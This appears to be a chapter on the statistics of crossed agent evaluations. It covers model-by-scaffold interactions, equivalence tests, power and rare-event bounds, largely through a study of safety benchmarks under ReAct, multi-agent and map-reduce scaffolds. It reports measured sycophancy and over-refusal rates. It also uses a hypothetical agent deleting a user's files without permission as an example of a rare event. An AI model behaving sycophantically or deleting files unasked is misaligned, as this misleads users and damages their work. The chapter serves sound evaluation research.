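$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ lies above it on average, $\beta_h$ is the same for scaffold $h$, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between repeated runs. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the pair's mean minus $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$. In the invented table, the overall mean is 40, model B lies 15 above it and scaffold Y lies 10 above it. The additive prediction for B in Y is 65 and the actual rate is 70, so $\gamma$ is 5. The same interaction is therefore 20 in the other form, 5 in this one and 10 in Yates's, so anyone comparing two studies has to convert their interactions to the same form first.

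### Effects that differ in size or in sign

Scaffold Y makes both invented models ask more questions, so its average effect of 20 points at least has the right direction for both. If Y instead lowered A's rate by 20 points and raised B's by 20, the average would be zero, and a developer who read only the average would conclude that the scaffold doesn't affect this behaviour.

When changing scaffolds helps one model and hurts another, the cause may be a difference between the scaffolds they were moved to rather than an interaction between model and scaffold. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared each model's performance on 570 cases in a scaffold associated with its own family and in a common scaffold, Inspect. DeepSeek succeeded 4.4 percentage points more often in its family's scaffold, DSH, than in Inspect, while GLM succeeded 6.8 points less often in its own, ZCode. These effects may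 differ in direction only because DSH is a better scaffold than ZCode. To find an interaction, the researchers would have to run both models in both DSH and ZCode.

A real interaction between model and scaffold can have a mundane cause. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-swe-agent. The deficit was associated with replies that were cut off at the output limit, because OpenCode does not continue them. A model that writes shorter replies would seldom reach the limit, so the same change of scaffold would hardly affect it.

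### The choice of scale

Whether there is an interaction at all can depend on the units. Suppose a scaffold raises one model's rate of clarifying questions from 5% to 10% and another's from 40% to 58.5%. The rises are 5 and 18.5 points, so the interaction is 13.5 points. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, researchers often use logistic regression, which works with the *odds*: the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. On that scale the two effects are the same:

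$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.05/0.95} \approx \frac{0.585/0.415}{0.40/0.60} \approx 2.11.$$

The scaffold multiplies both models' odds by 2.11, so a logistic regression would show no interaction. Effects can also be equal in percentage points but differ in odds. A rise from 5% to 15% and one from 45% to 55% are both 10 points, but the odds ratios are 3.35 and 1.49.

Someone who runs a product will usually want the difference in percentage points, because it shows how many more questions customers will see. A researcher studying an underlying disposition has a harder problem, because the disposition can't be observed and nobody knows how it translates into a rate. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that when psychology experiments measure the probability of a response, conclusions about the underlying process require some account of how it translates into that probability.

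We can still interpret some interactions if we know only that a stronger disposition gives a higher rate. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) restates Loftus's result that an interaction is removable unless it is a crossover. An interaction is removable if some change of scale would make it vanish. In a crossover, the scaffold raises one model's rate and lowers the other's, or the models change places in the ranking. Stretching or squeezing the scale cannot remove a crossover, because it keeps the rates in the same order.

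In a two-by-two table, you can quickly check whether a change of scale could remove the interaction. Halving the difference of differences puts the interaction in the same units as the main effects. The scaffold's two simple effects are its main effect plus and minus this number, so they have opposite signs only if this number is larger than the main effect. The same holds for the model. An interaction is therefore removable when it is the smallest of the three effects. In the invented table, the main effects are 30 and 20 and the interaction is 10, so a suitable scale would remove it.

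*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the warning to main effects. With two models and two scaffolds, there are two main effects and an interaction, and the paper argues that the smallest of the three is uninterpretable. If the smallest is the scaffold's main effect, even its direction may depend on the scale.

### Six models, three scaffolds and four safety tests

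Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a large crossed experiment on tendencies, and it contains an interaction that no change of scale can remove. He tested February 2026 versions of six models: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question in a direct call, with no scaffold beyond a standard system prompt, and again in three scaffolds:

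- ReAct, the reasoning-and-acting loop from earlier sections, runs here for up to five rounds. Its tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, the model drafts an answer, a second copy of it criticises the draft, and the model may revise once. The critic's prompt tells it to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content.
- In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, and separate calls to the model, the workers, answer one each. A final call, the reducer, combines their answers.

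The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA (817) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the sycophancy set (500), the user signals an opinion before asking for the model's. The last 500, from XSTest and OR-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful. These take free-text answers, and the rest are multiple choice. The experiment therefore measures how models answer questions inside a scaffold and gives no evidence about how they act over a long task.

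The full crossing gave 2,617 × 6 × 4 = 62,808 records. Gringras excluded 2,696 and analysed 60,112. Most were excluded because the service had answered 2,000 sycophancy calls with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover five models.

He pre-registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules and the main analysis, and he lists where he departed from the plan. One benchmark in the original plan turned out to test knowledge about AI instead of sycophancy, so he registered a replacement in an addendum. He also added Mistral Large 2 later and replaced the planned regression with a simpler one:

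$$\ln\frac{P(\text{safe})}{1-P(\text{safe})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{scaffold}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{benchmark}}.$$

This equation gives each scaffold one effect for all models, and he tested for interactions separately.

Averaged across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers to direct calls were safe. The rate was about 0.8 points lower with ReAct (75.1%) and the multi-agent scaffold (75.0%), and 7.3 points lower with map-reduce (68.6%), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. "Safe" means something different on each benchmark, so these averages describe only this mix of questions.

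### Showing that an effect is negligible

A non-significant result does not show that a scaffold has no effect, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule that out. The researcher first sets a margin within which a difference would not matter. Gringras chose 2 points, which he considers the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The data must then reject two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the true effect is −2 or lower, and that it is +2 or higher. Both are rejected when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

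The interval for ReAct ran from −1.19 to −0.30, and the one for the multi-agent scaffold ran from −1.37 to −0.28. Both exclude zero, so the effects are detectable, but they are small enough on average to fall within the margin for effects that don't matter.

The averages hide a good deal of cancellation.

**Change from the direct call, in percentage points, averaged over models**

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
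| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

Only four of these 12 effects passed the equivalence test: ReAct's on the first three benchmarks and the multi-agent scaffold's on XSTest/OR-Bench. The multi-agent scaffold passed overall because its loss on BBQ offset its gains elsewhere. Without BBQ, Gringras's figures imply an average gain of about 2.3 points, which is outside the margin.

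The critic's warnings about bias seem to have made the models answer "unknown" too readily, which may explain the loss on BBQ. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions the passage answers, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions it doesn't, where "unknown" is correct.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Gringras tested whether the scaffolds affected all six models alike by adding 5 × 3 = 15 product terms to the regression. If they had, the test statistic would be around 15, but it was 493.2 (p < 10⁻⁹⁴). Map-reduce lowered the overall rate of safe answers by 15.5 points for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek, but raised it by 0.9 for Llama 4 and 0.8 for Gemini, which had no sycophancy data.

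The test uses the log-odds scale, so a very small p-value does not by itself rule out a removable interaction, but the sycophancy results do rule one out.

**Non-sycophantic answers (%)**

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
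| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

Across the five models combined, map-reduce changed the sycophancy rate by 0.4 points, which was not significant. Yet on the same questions it made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama much less so, a difference of 35.6 points. Because the two models moved in opposite directions, the interaction holds on any scale that keeps the rates in order.

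The scaffold's average effect on these two models is much less solid, because it is small enough to depend on the scale. It looks negligible in percentage points, at +1.0 against 20.2 for the models' main effect and 17.8 for the halved interaction. The same four percentages give an effect that looks considerable in odds. Map-reduce cut Opus's odds by about half and multiplied Llama's by 3.4, a geometric average increase of 30%.

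Part of Llama's rise may be noise. If the scaffold garbled the questions, the models' answers would move towards chance, and a model answering a two-option question at random resists the user half the time. That would raise Llama's rate from 11% but barely change Opus's 49%, so it cannot explain Opus's fall.

Unreadable answers explain some of Opus's losses. The scorer counted any reply without a recognisable choice as unsafe. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, such replies rose from 0.3% of Opus's answers in direct calls to 5.7% in map-reduce. Excluding them reduces Opus's overall loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

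Gringras also looked for a cause in the sub-questions, which each model writes for itself. Opus mentioned the user's political leaning, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the items, and Llama did for 25.8%. Both models gave in to the user more often on those items. Opus resisted in 18.7% of them and 46.0% of the rest, while Llama resisted in 12.4% and 35.8%. The scaffold's code was the same for both models, but their workers received different prompts.

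This analysis was exploratory, and he does not claim that the mentions caused the sycophancy. The items that lead a model to mention the user's politics may be ones on which it would have agreed anyway. Even if the whole association were causal, an Opus that mentioned the user's politics as often as Llama did would have resisted in about 39% of cases, still 10 points below its rate in direct calls.

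### The missing answer options

When a model in the map-reduce scaffold broke up a multiple-choice question, it usually left the answer options out of the sub-questions, which changes how to read all of the scaffold's results. Gringras traced 150 runs. Option markers appeared in 75 of the original prompts (some questions have no options), but in none of the 150 prompts to the first worker, three of the 148 to the second and five of the 125 to the third. The workers were therefore usually answering an open question, and the reducer saw the options but had to choose one based on the workers' answers.

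The effect of the scaffold is confounded with the effect of the question's form. In a test of how much the form matters, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

**Safe or correct answers by question format (%; differences computed before rounding)**

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
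| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The effect of format also depends on the model. On sycophancy, Opus scored 32.9 points better in the open-ended format than in multiple choice, while GPT-5.2 scored only 2.9 points better. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice but Opus in the open-ended format. Some of this may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

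Half of these answers came from a modified map-reduce, in which three workers each saw the full question and a fourth call combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without the map-reduce. On open questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. Extra calls and a final merging step therefore have little effect overall when every call has the whole question.

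The losses under map-reduce more likely come from the handover than directly from the question format, because open questions raised TruthfulQA scores by 5.7 points while map-reduce lowered them by 19.3. At the handover, the reducer has to match free-form partial answers to a list of options that the workers never saw.

In a more direct test, Gringras put the answer options back into every worker's prompt, with a note to take them into account, and reran 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions with five models.

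**Safe answers out of 200**

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the five models gave 173 fewer safe answers out of 1,000 under map-reduce, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them. Opus lost 16 points in the original version but only 1.5 with the options restored, while Llama lost 7.5 in both. Using the original figures to measure how well each model's safety survives scaffolding would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

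The questions about AI that were first registered by mistake served as a control because they have no safety content. On 500 of these questions, no scaffold significantly lowered any model's accuracy. This suggests that map-reduce does not damage every multiple-choice test equally, but the control has two weaknesses. First, 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong under map-reduce, and the switches in each direction nearly cancelled out. Second, Opus got only 49.2% of these two-option questions right in direct calls, about the rate expected from guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

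### What remains attributable to the scaffold

The map-reduce scaffold caused the lower scores, since the models and questions were the same, and anyone who deployed this code would get the same loss. But the loss is much weaker evidence that scaffolding in general makes models less safe. On the two benchmarks that Gringras rechecked, about 60% of the loss disappeared once the workers could see the options, and about 7 points remained.

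He ruled out longer reasoning as the main cause of the loss. When he prompted five models to reason at length with the options in view, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered the same models' scores by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions. The loss also varied with the map-reduce design. In a small comparison using DeepSeek and 50 BBQ questions, his version lowered the score by 28 points, while one built with LangChain, whose workers also saw the original question, lowered it by 4.

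The wording of the prompts also matters. In a further experiment, several prompt chains made the same four calls and differed only in how strongly they told the model to check for bias. The mildest wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The strongest lowered it by 2.3 points in Opus and by 22.0 in Mistral. The effects should therefore be attributed to structure and prompts together, and the author says that the main experiment cannot separate the two.

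Map-reduce has opposite effects on sycophancy in Opus and Llama. These measurements are well established, but the cause is not yet known. The loss of the answer options may well be involved, since Opus's answers on this benchmark depend heavily on the format, but nobody has run the sycophancy test with the options restored.

The ReAct result also applies more narrowly than the name "ReAct" might imply. This scaffold calls the model again only after a tool call, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct records with iteration data include a tool call. In the other three-quarters, ReAct was a single call with a different prompt. It is therefore not very surprising that the scaffold was equivalent to a direct call, and the result may not hold for agents that search the web or run code.

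Gringras built the pipeline mainly with Opus 4.6, which is a conflict of interest because Opus was also one of the models tested. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. When he repeated the analysis without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points, the small effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were no longer significant, and the interaction between model and scaffold remained strong. But without Opus, the largest fall in non-sycophantic answers under map-reduce is DeepSeek's 4.2 points, which could be chance. The clearest case of a scaffold changing models in opposite directions therefore depends on Opus, and it needs replication with a pipeline built independently of Opus.

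Llama 4 tends to mention several options before it settles on one, so the scoring code takes the last valid answer in each reply. That rule raised Llama's measured BBQ accuracy in direct calls from 76.7% to 93.0% and hardly affected the other models. If a model discusses several options in one scaffold but gives only its answer in another, a poor scoring rule can create an apparent interaction between model and scaffold even when the model's final answers are the same.

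### Do models keep their ranking?

A common way to summarise a model is to average its scores over many conditions. Gringras estimated how far such an average would preserve the ranking of models if the scaffolds and benchmarks were different. The *generalizability coefficient* is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{ms}/n_s + \sigma^2_{mb}/n_b + \sigma^2_{msb}/(n_s n_b)}.$$

The numerator $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance of the models' true averages. The other terms measure how much the models' relative positions shift with the scaffold, the benchmark and the combination of the two, and they shrink as the numbers of scaffolds $n_s$ and benchmarks $n_b$ grow. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly stable ranking. With four conditions, four benchmarks and the five models with complete data, he obtained 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Five models are too few to tell whether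 the average is almost worthless or quite dependable.

He also measured how much of the variation in single answers each factor accounts for. The benchmark accounts for 15.1% and the scaffold for 0.5%. The benchmark's share is large partly because safe answers are much rarer on some benchmarks than on others. In direct calls, the models gave safe answers to 90.8% of BBQ questions and 33.8% of sycophancy questions. The interaction between model and scaffold also accounts for only 0.5%, even though it includes the opposite effects on Opus and Llama. A small share of the overall variation can therefore include large effects for particular models and benchmarks. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four conditions.

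How well model rankings hold up when only the scaffold changes seems to depend on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models by their scores on the same tasks. The reliability was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, although the interval around the lower figure runs from 0.004 to 0.577. In the banking experiment, which measured compliance, qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models in a scaffold with a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant in one where it could reach the policy only by searching (82.1%). The intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, so the researchers treat the changes in rank as a warning about testing in one scaffold.

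*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger reversals in a crossed study of task success. On a set of software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview did better than MiniMax M3 with one scaffold and worse with another. On a test of planning over long contexts, it did worse than MiniMax M3 with the first scaffold and better with the second.

**Average task success over four attempts (%)**

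| Model | Software repairs, Codex CLI | Software repairs, OpenCode | Long-context planning, Codex CLI | Long-context planning, OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 | 50.7 | 31.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 | 87.0 | 21.0 |

With 45 repair tasks, DeepSeek's 5.6-point lead in Codex CLI could be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for MiniMax's 30.6-point lead in OpenCode. A scaffold that suits a model on one kind of task may not suit it on another. MiniMax solved about twice as many repair tasks in OpenCode as in Codex CLI, but about four times as many planning tasks in Codex CLI.

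Zhang and colleagues also calculated the interaction for how often a run ends normally and leaves a result that the evaluator can score, which is closer to behaviour. They used the same measure as *MedicalHarness*, the deviation from an additive prediction. For Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI, the deviation was −17.6 points on the software repairs, +14.4 on the long-context tasks and +0.1 on average over six benchmarks. On one benchmark, VitaBench, no pairing deviated by more than a point, because the rates were all so close to 100% that they could hardly differ.

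In some runs on a test of multi-day office work, Kimi planned an action in its reasoning and then produced neither the action nor a message. This happened in 40.5% of its runs in Pi CLI, 6.75% in Codex CLI and none in OpenCode or DeepAgents. Someone who saw only the Pi runs might think this was a habit of the model. Only Kimi's runs were checked for this, so it is unknown whether Pi has the same effect on models in general.

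## How many runs, tasks, models and scaffolds are enough?

An experimenter can add repeated runs, tasks, models or scaffolds, each of which reduces a different kind of error. Which to add depends on the claim. Suppose agents seem to ask more questions in scaffold Y than in scaffold X. Enough repeated runs will settle whether this is true for the models and tasks in the experiment. The experimenter needs many tasks to claim that it holds for tasks of this kind in general, and many models to claim that it holds for models in general.

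Take an experiment that compares two scaffolds using $n_M$ models, $n_T$ tasks and $r$ runs of each model on each task in each scaffold. The variance of the estimated average effect of the scaffold is

$$\frac{\tau^2_M}{n_M} + \frac{\tau^2_T}{n_T} + \frac{\tau^2_{MT}}{n_M n_T} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n_M n_T r}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance between repeated runs of one configuration on one task. The other three variances measure how much the scaffold's true effect differs between models ($\tau^2_M$), between tasks ($\tau^2_T$), and between particular combinations of model and task ($\tau^2_{MT}$). Extra runs reduce only the last term. Extra tasks leave the first term unchanged, and extra models leave the second unchanged.

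In an invented example, two models each attempt 100 tasks five times in each scaffold, giving 500 runs per cell. The scaffold's effect has a standard deviation of 6 points between models, 15 between tasks and 10 between model-task combinations. The behaviour occurs in about 90% of runs, so $\sigma^2$ is at most 90 × 10 = 900 squared points. The standard error is then 1.3 points for a claim about these models on these tasks, 2.1 for a claim that extends to new tasks, and 4.7 for one that also extends to new models. Unlimited repeats would lower the last figure only to 4.6. Using eight models with one run per task would lower it to 3.0, with 800 runs per scaffold instead of 1,000.

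### How much changes when nothing changes

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' success rates vary from one run of a benchmark to the next. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Each combination's highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

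A temperature of 0 should make a model always choose its most probable next word fragment, but runs still varied because inference software introduces small numerical differences. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 word fragments, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Temperature 0 can also change the agent under study. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

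In the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation of its success rate between runs would be 2.1 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies that about half the variance in single outcomes comes from variation between runs of the same task and the rest from differences between tasks.

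Scores can also vary as much between runs of the same agent as they do when the agent is changed. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) built 432 versions of an agent by crossing three model sizes with different amounts of information, reasoning, time and encouragement to verify answers. They ran each version five times on each of four scientific tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same version. Five runs are too few to judge any one version, but each model size appears in 144 versions, so its average on a task rests on 720 runs, before exclusions.

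Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of rerunning the same configuration. On 45 hard coding tasks, rerunning a configuration changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. On 12 tasks, exactly one of two scaffolds succeeded in each of two rounds. The same scaffold succeeded both times on five of these tasks, and the successful scaffold switched on the other seven, so neither scaffold had a set of tasks on which it reliably beat the other. In a similar comparison of two models, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

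A single run can produce a false scaffold effect. In the first run on a set of 447 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had nearly equal success rates in three scaffolds. In the second run, its success rate was 3.4 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han also cite *Deployment decision reliability* (Srinivasan, 2026), which divides the variance in agents' outcomes among its sources. The choice of agent alone accounted for less than 3% of the variance, while the interaction between agent and task accounted for 7 to 23%. If these figures hold, which agent looks better depends heavily on the tasks the experimenter picks.

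All these figures concern task success. The rate of a behaviour such as asking questions may vary more or less between runs than task success does, so it is worth repeating a few configurations in a pilot before choosing the number of runs.

### The smallest difference an experiment can detect

*Power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which requires the true effect to be about 2.80 times the standard error of its estimate. The significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors above that for 80% of estimates to exceed it.

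Suppose two models each run in two scaffolds, with 500 independent runs per cell, and a behaviour occurs in 90% of runs. The variance of one yes-or-no outcome is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The scaffold's main effect compares 1,000 runs with 1,000, its simple effect for one model compares 500 with 500, and the interaction combines four cells of 500. The standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.09}{1000}} = 0.0134, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.09}{500}} = 0.0190, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.09}{500}} = 0.0268.$$

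Multiplying by 2.80 gives the smallest detectable differences.

**Smallest difference detectable with 80% power, 500 independent runs per cell (percentage points)**

| Effect | Behaviour occurs in 90% of runs | Behaviour occurs in 50% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffold, averaged over two models | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Scaffold, for one model | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 7.5 | 12.5 |

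Halving any of these figures takes four times as many runs.

Gringras gives a smallest detectable difference of about 5.8 points for a single comparison with the same base rate, sample size and power. This is larger than the 5.3 in the table because the table uses the variance at 90% for both groups, whereas he considers a drop. If the rate falls from 90% to 84%, the second group's variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.13. Allowing for this gives 5.9 points, close to his figure. If the rate rises from 90%, the variance shrinks and the smallest detectable difference is about 4.7 points.

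Interactions are harder to detect than main effects because their standard error is twice as large and they are often smaller. Suppose a scaffold lowers the rate of a behaviour by 6 points in one model and 10 in another. The main effect is the average, 8 points, and the interaction is the difference, 4 points. The interaction is half as large and has twice the standard error, so its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many runs. At the 90% base rate, detecting the main effect would take about 110 runs per cell, and detecting the interaction would take about 1,770. The statistician Andrew Gelman popularised this 16-fold rule in 2018.

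The rule depends on the size of the interaction. If the scaffold lowers the rate by 16 points in one model and has no effect in the other, the main effect is still 8 points but the interaction is 16, and both need about 110 runs per cell. The rule also assumes that the interaction is the difference between the scaffold's effects in the two models. Yates's convention halves this difference, and in those units an interaction half the size of the main effect needs only four times as much data as the main effect.

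### Using the same tasks in every cell

The calculations above assume that all runs are independent. In practice, experimenters usually give every configuration the same tasks, which makes comparisons more precise because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

For example, two configurations each attempt the same 500 tasks once, and each shows the behaviour in 90% of them. If the outcomes were independent, the configurations would differ on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of tasks. Suppose they differ on only 8%, because the same tasks tend to bring out the behaviour in both. The standard error of the difference falls from 1.90 points to

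$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08}{500}} = 0.0126,$$

or 1.26 points, and the smallest detectable difference falls from 5.3 points to 3.5. Getting the same precision with separate tasks would take 1,125 per configuration. The analysis has to compare outcomes task by task to gain this precision.

Even a paired comparison can miss large differences when the experiment is very small. On Liu and Han's 45 tasks, two runs have different outcomes on about six. If all six differences favour the same scaffold, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, but a single difference in the other direction raises it above 0.05. Liu and Han calculate that they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points with 80% power.

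Repeating a task is different from adding one. Ten runs on a vague request may all contain a clarifying question, while ten runs on a precise request contain none. Let $\rho$ be the share of variance that lies between tasks. With $r$ runs per task, the variance of a cell's average is larger than it would be with independent runs by a factor of

$$1 + (r-1)\rho.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, about the value implied by DeepSWE-preview's results, 50 tasks with ten runs each give a factor of 5.5. Those 500 runs estimate how often the behaviour occurs on tasks in general about as precisely as 91 independent runs would. When two cells use the same tasks, part of this extra variance cancels out of the comparison, but any variation in the scaffold's effect from task to task remains.

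A clustered bootstrap is a common way to handle both problems. It estimates the error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Starace drew whole questions at random, with replacement, and kept all three attempts at each question together. To compare scaffolds, he used the same drawn questions for all three. Drawing single attempts instead would have counted three attempts at one question as if they came from three different questions.

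When the number of runs is fixed and the claim is about tasks in general, running new tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones. Some repeats are still necessary to measure run-to-run noise or to study consistency itself.

### Four tasks in fifteen

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, comes with four scaffolds of its own. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, report that switching between them changed the same model's average reward by up to 0.267 and also changed the ranking of models. The comparison covers three models with 15 tasks per cell, so 0.267 corresponds to four tasks.

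When one scaffold succeeds on nine of 15 tasks and the other succeeds on five of the same 15, only the tasks with different outcomes are informative. The evidence for a difference is strongest if exactly four outcomes differ and all four favour the same scaffold. A fair coin gives the same result four times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so even this case is not significant. If six outcomes differ, with five favouring one scaffold and one favouring the other, the p-value rises to 0.22. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives p = 0.27, which is not significant either.

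The 0.267 difference is also the largest of 18, since four scaffolds form six pairs for each of the three models. If the scaffolds had no effect, and each model had an even chance on eight of the tasks and always got the same result on the other seven, 29% of models would still show a gap of at least four tasks between their best and worst scaffolds. With three models, at least one would show such a gap 64% of the time.

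Chance alone could easily produce the reported swing. A real effect of this size would still matter a great deal, and 15 tasks are too few to rule one out. With success rates near 50%, detecting a 27-point difference between two scaffolds chosen in advance would take about 55 independent tasks per cell.

Starace's measure of sensitivity to scaffolds, the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, has the same weakness. It can never be negative, so chance alone makes it positive. GPT-5.5 had differences of 4 and 6 points on the two levels of question difficulty, with confidence intervals that narrowly exclude zero. This is weak evidence of a scaffold effect. Testing whether all three scaffolds have equal rates would avoid the problem.

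### Behaviours that never appear

Some of the most important behaviours are rare, such as deleting a user's files without permission. If an agent never does this in 300 independent runs, its true rate may still be about 1%. An agent with rate $p$ avoids the behaviour in all 300 runs with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.010.$$

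If a behaviour never occurs in a set of independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 runs with no occurrence.

The bound assumes independent runs on tasks like those the agent will meet in use. Repeating ten tasks 30 times each gives 300 runs, but the agent may never meet the conditions that trigger the behaviour. If one task in 20 contains those conditions, a random sample of ten tasks has a 60% chance of including no such task, however many times each is repeated.

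Comparing cells takes even more data. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate with 80% power takes about 2,300 runs in each cell. An experimenter who finds no occurrences in any of four cells can put an upper limit on each rate but learns almost nothing about whether the scaffold doubles one of them.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model had to choose between retrying and skipping a request after a fault in a data service. It never skipped in 120 episodes. The simple bound allows a rate of up to 2.5%, but the researchers argue that more episodes of this kind would not help, because their test needed agents to make both choices. It is better to choose tasks that make the rare behaviour more likely. This can show whether a scaffold encourages the behaviour, but the measured rate applies only to those tasks, not to ordinary use.

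### Claims about models or scaffolds in general

More runs cannot make up for too few models when the claim is about models in general. Statisticians call a factor *fixed* if its levels are the only ones of interest, and *random* if its levels stand for a larger population. If an experiment runs every model on every task, and both the models and the tasks stand for larger populations, it has crossed random factors, and the number of models and the number of tasks each limit how far its result generalises.

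Gringras's map-reduce results show how much wider a confidence interval can become when it covers models beyond those tested. The average loss was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1, but that interval describes only his six models. The individual models changed by −15.5, −15.1, −6.9, −6.1, +0.8 and +0.9 points. Treated as a sample from a population of models, these six values have a mean of −7.0 and a standard deviation of 7.2. The standard error is $7.2/\sqrt{6} = 3.0$, and with only six values the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, from −14.6 to +0.6. This interval includes zero, so the data don't establish whether the scaffold lowers safety in the average model.

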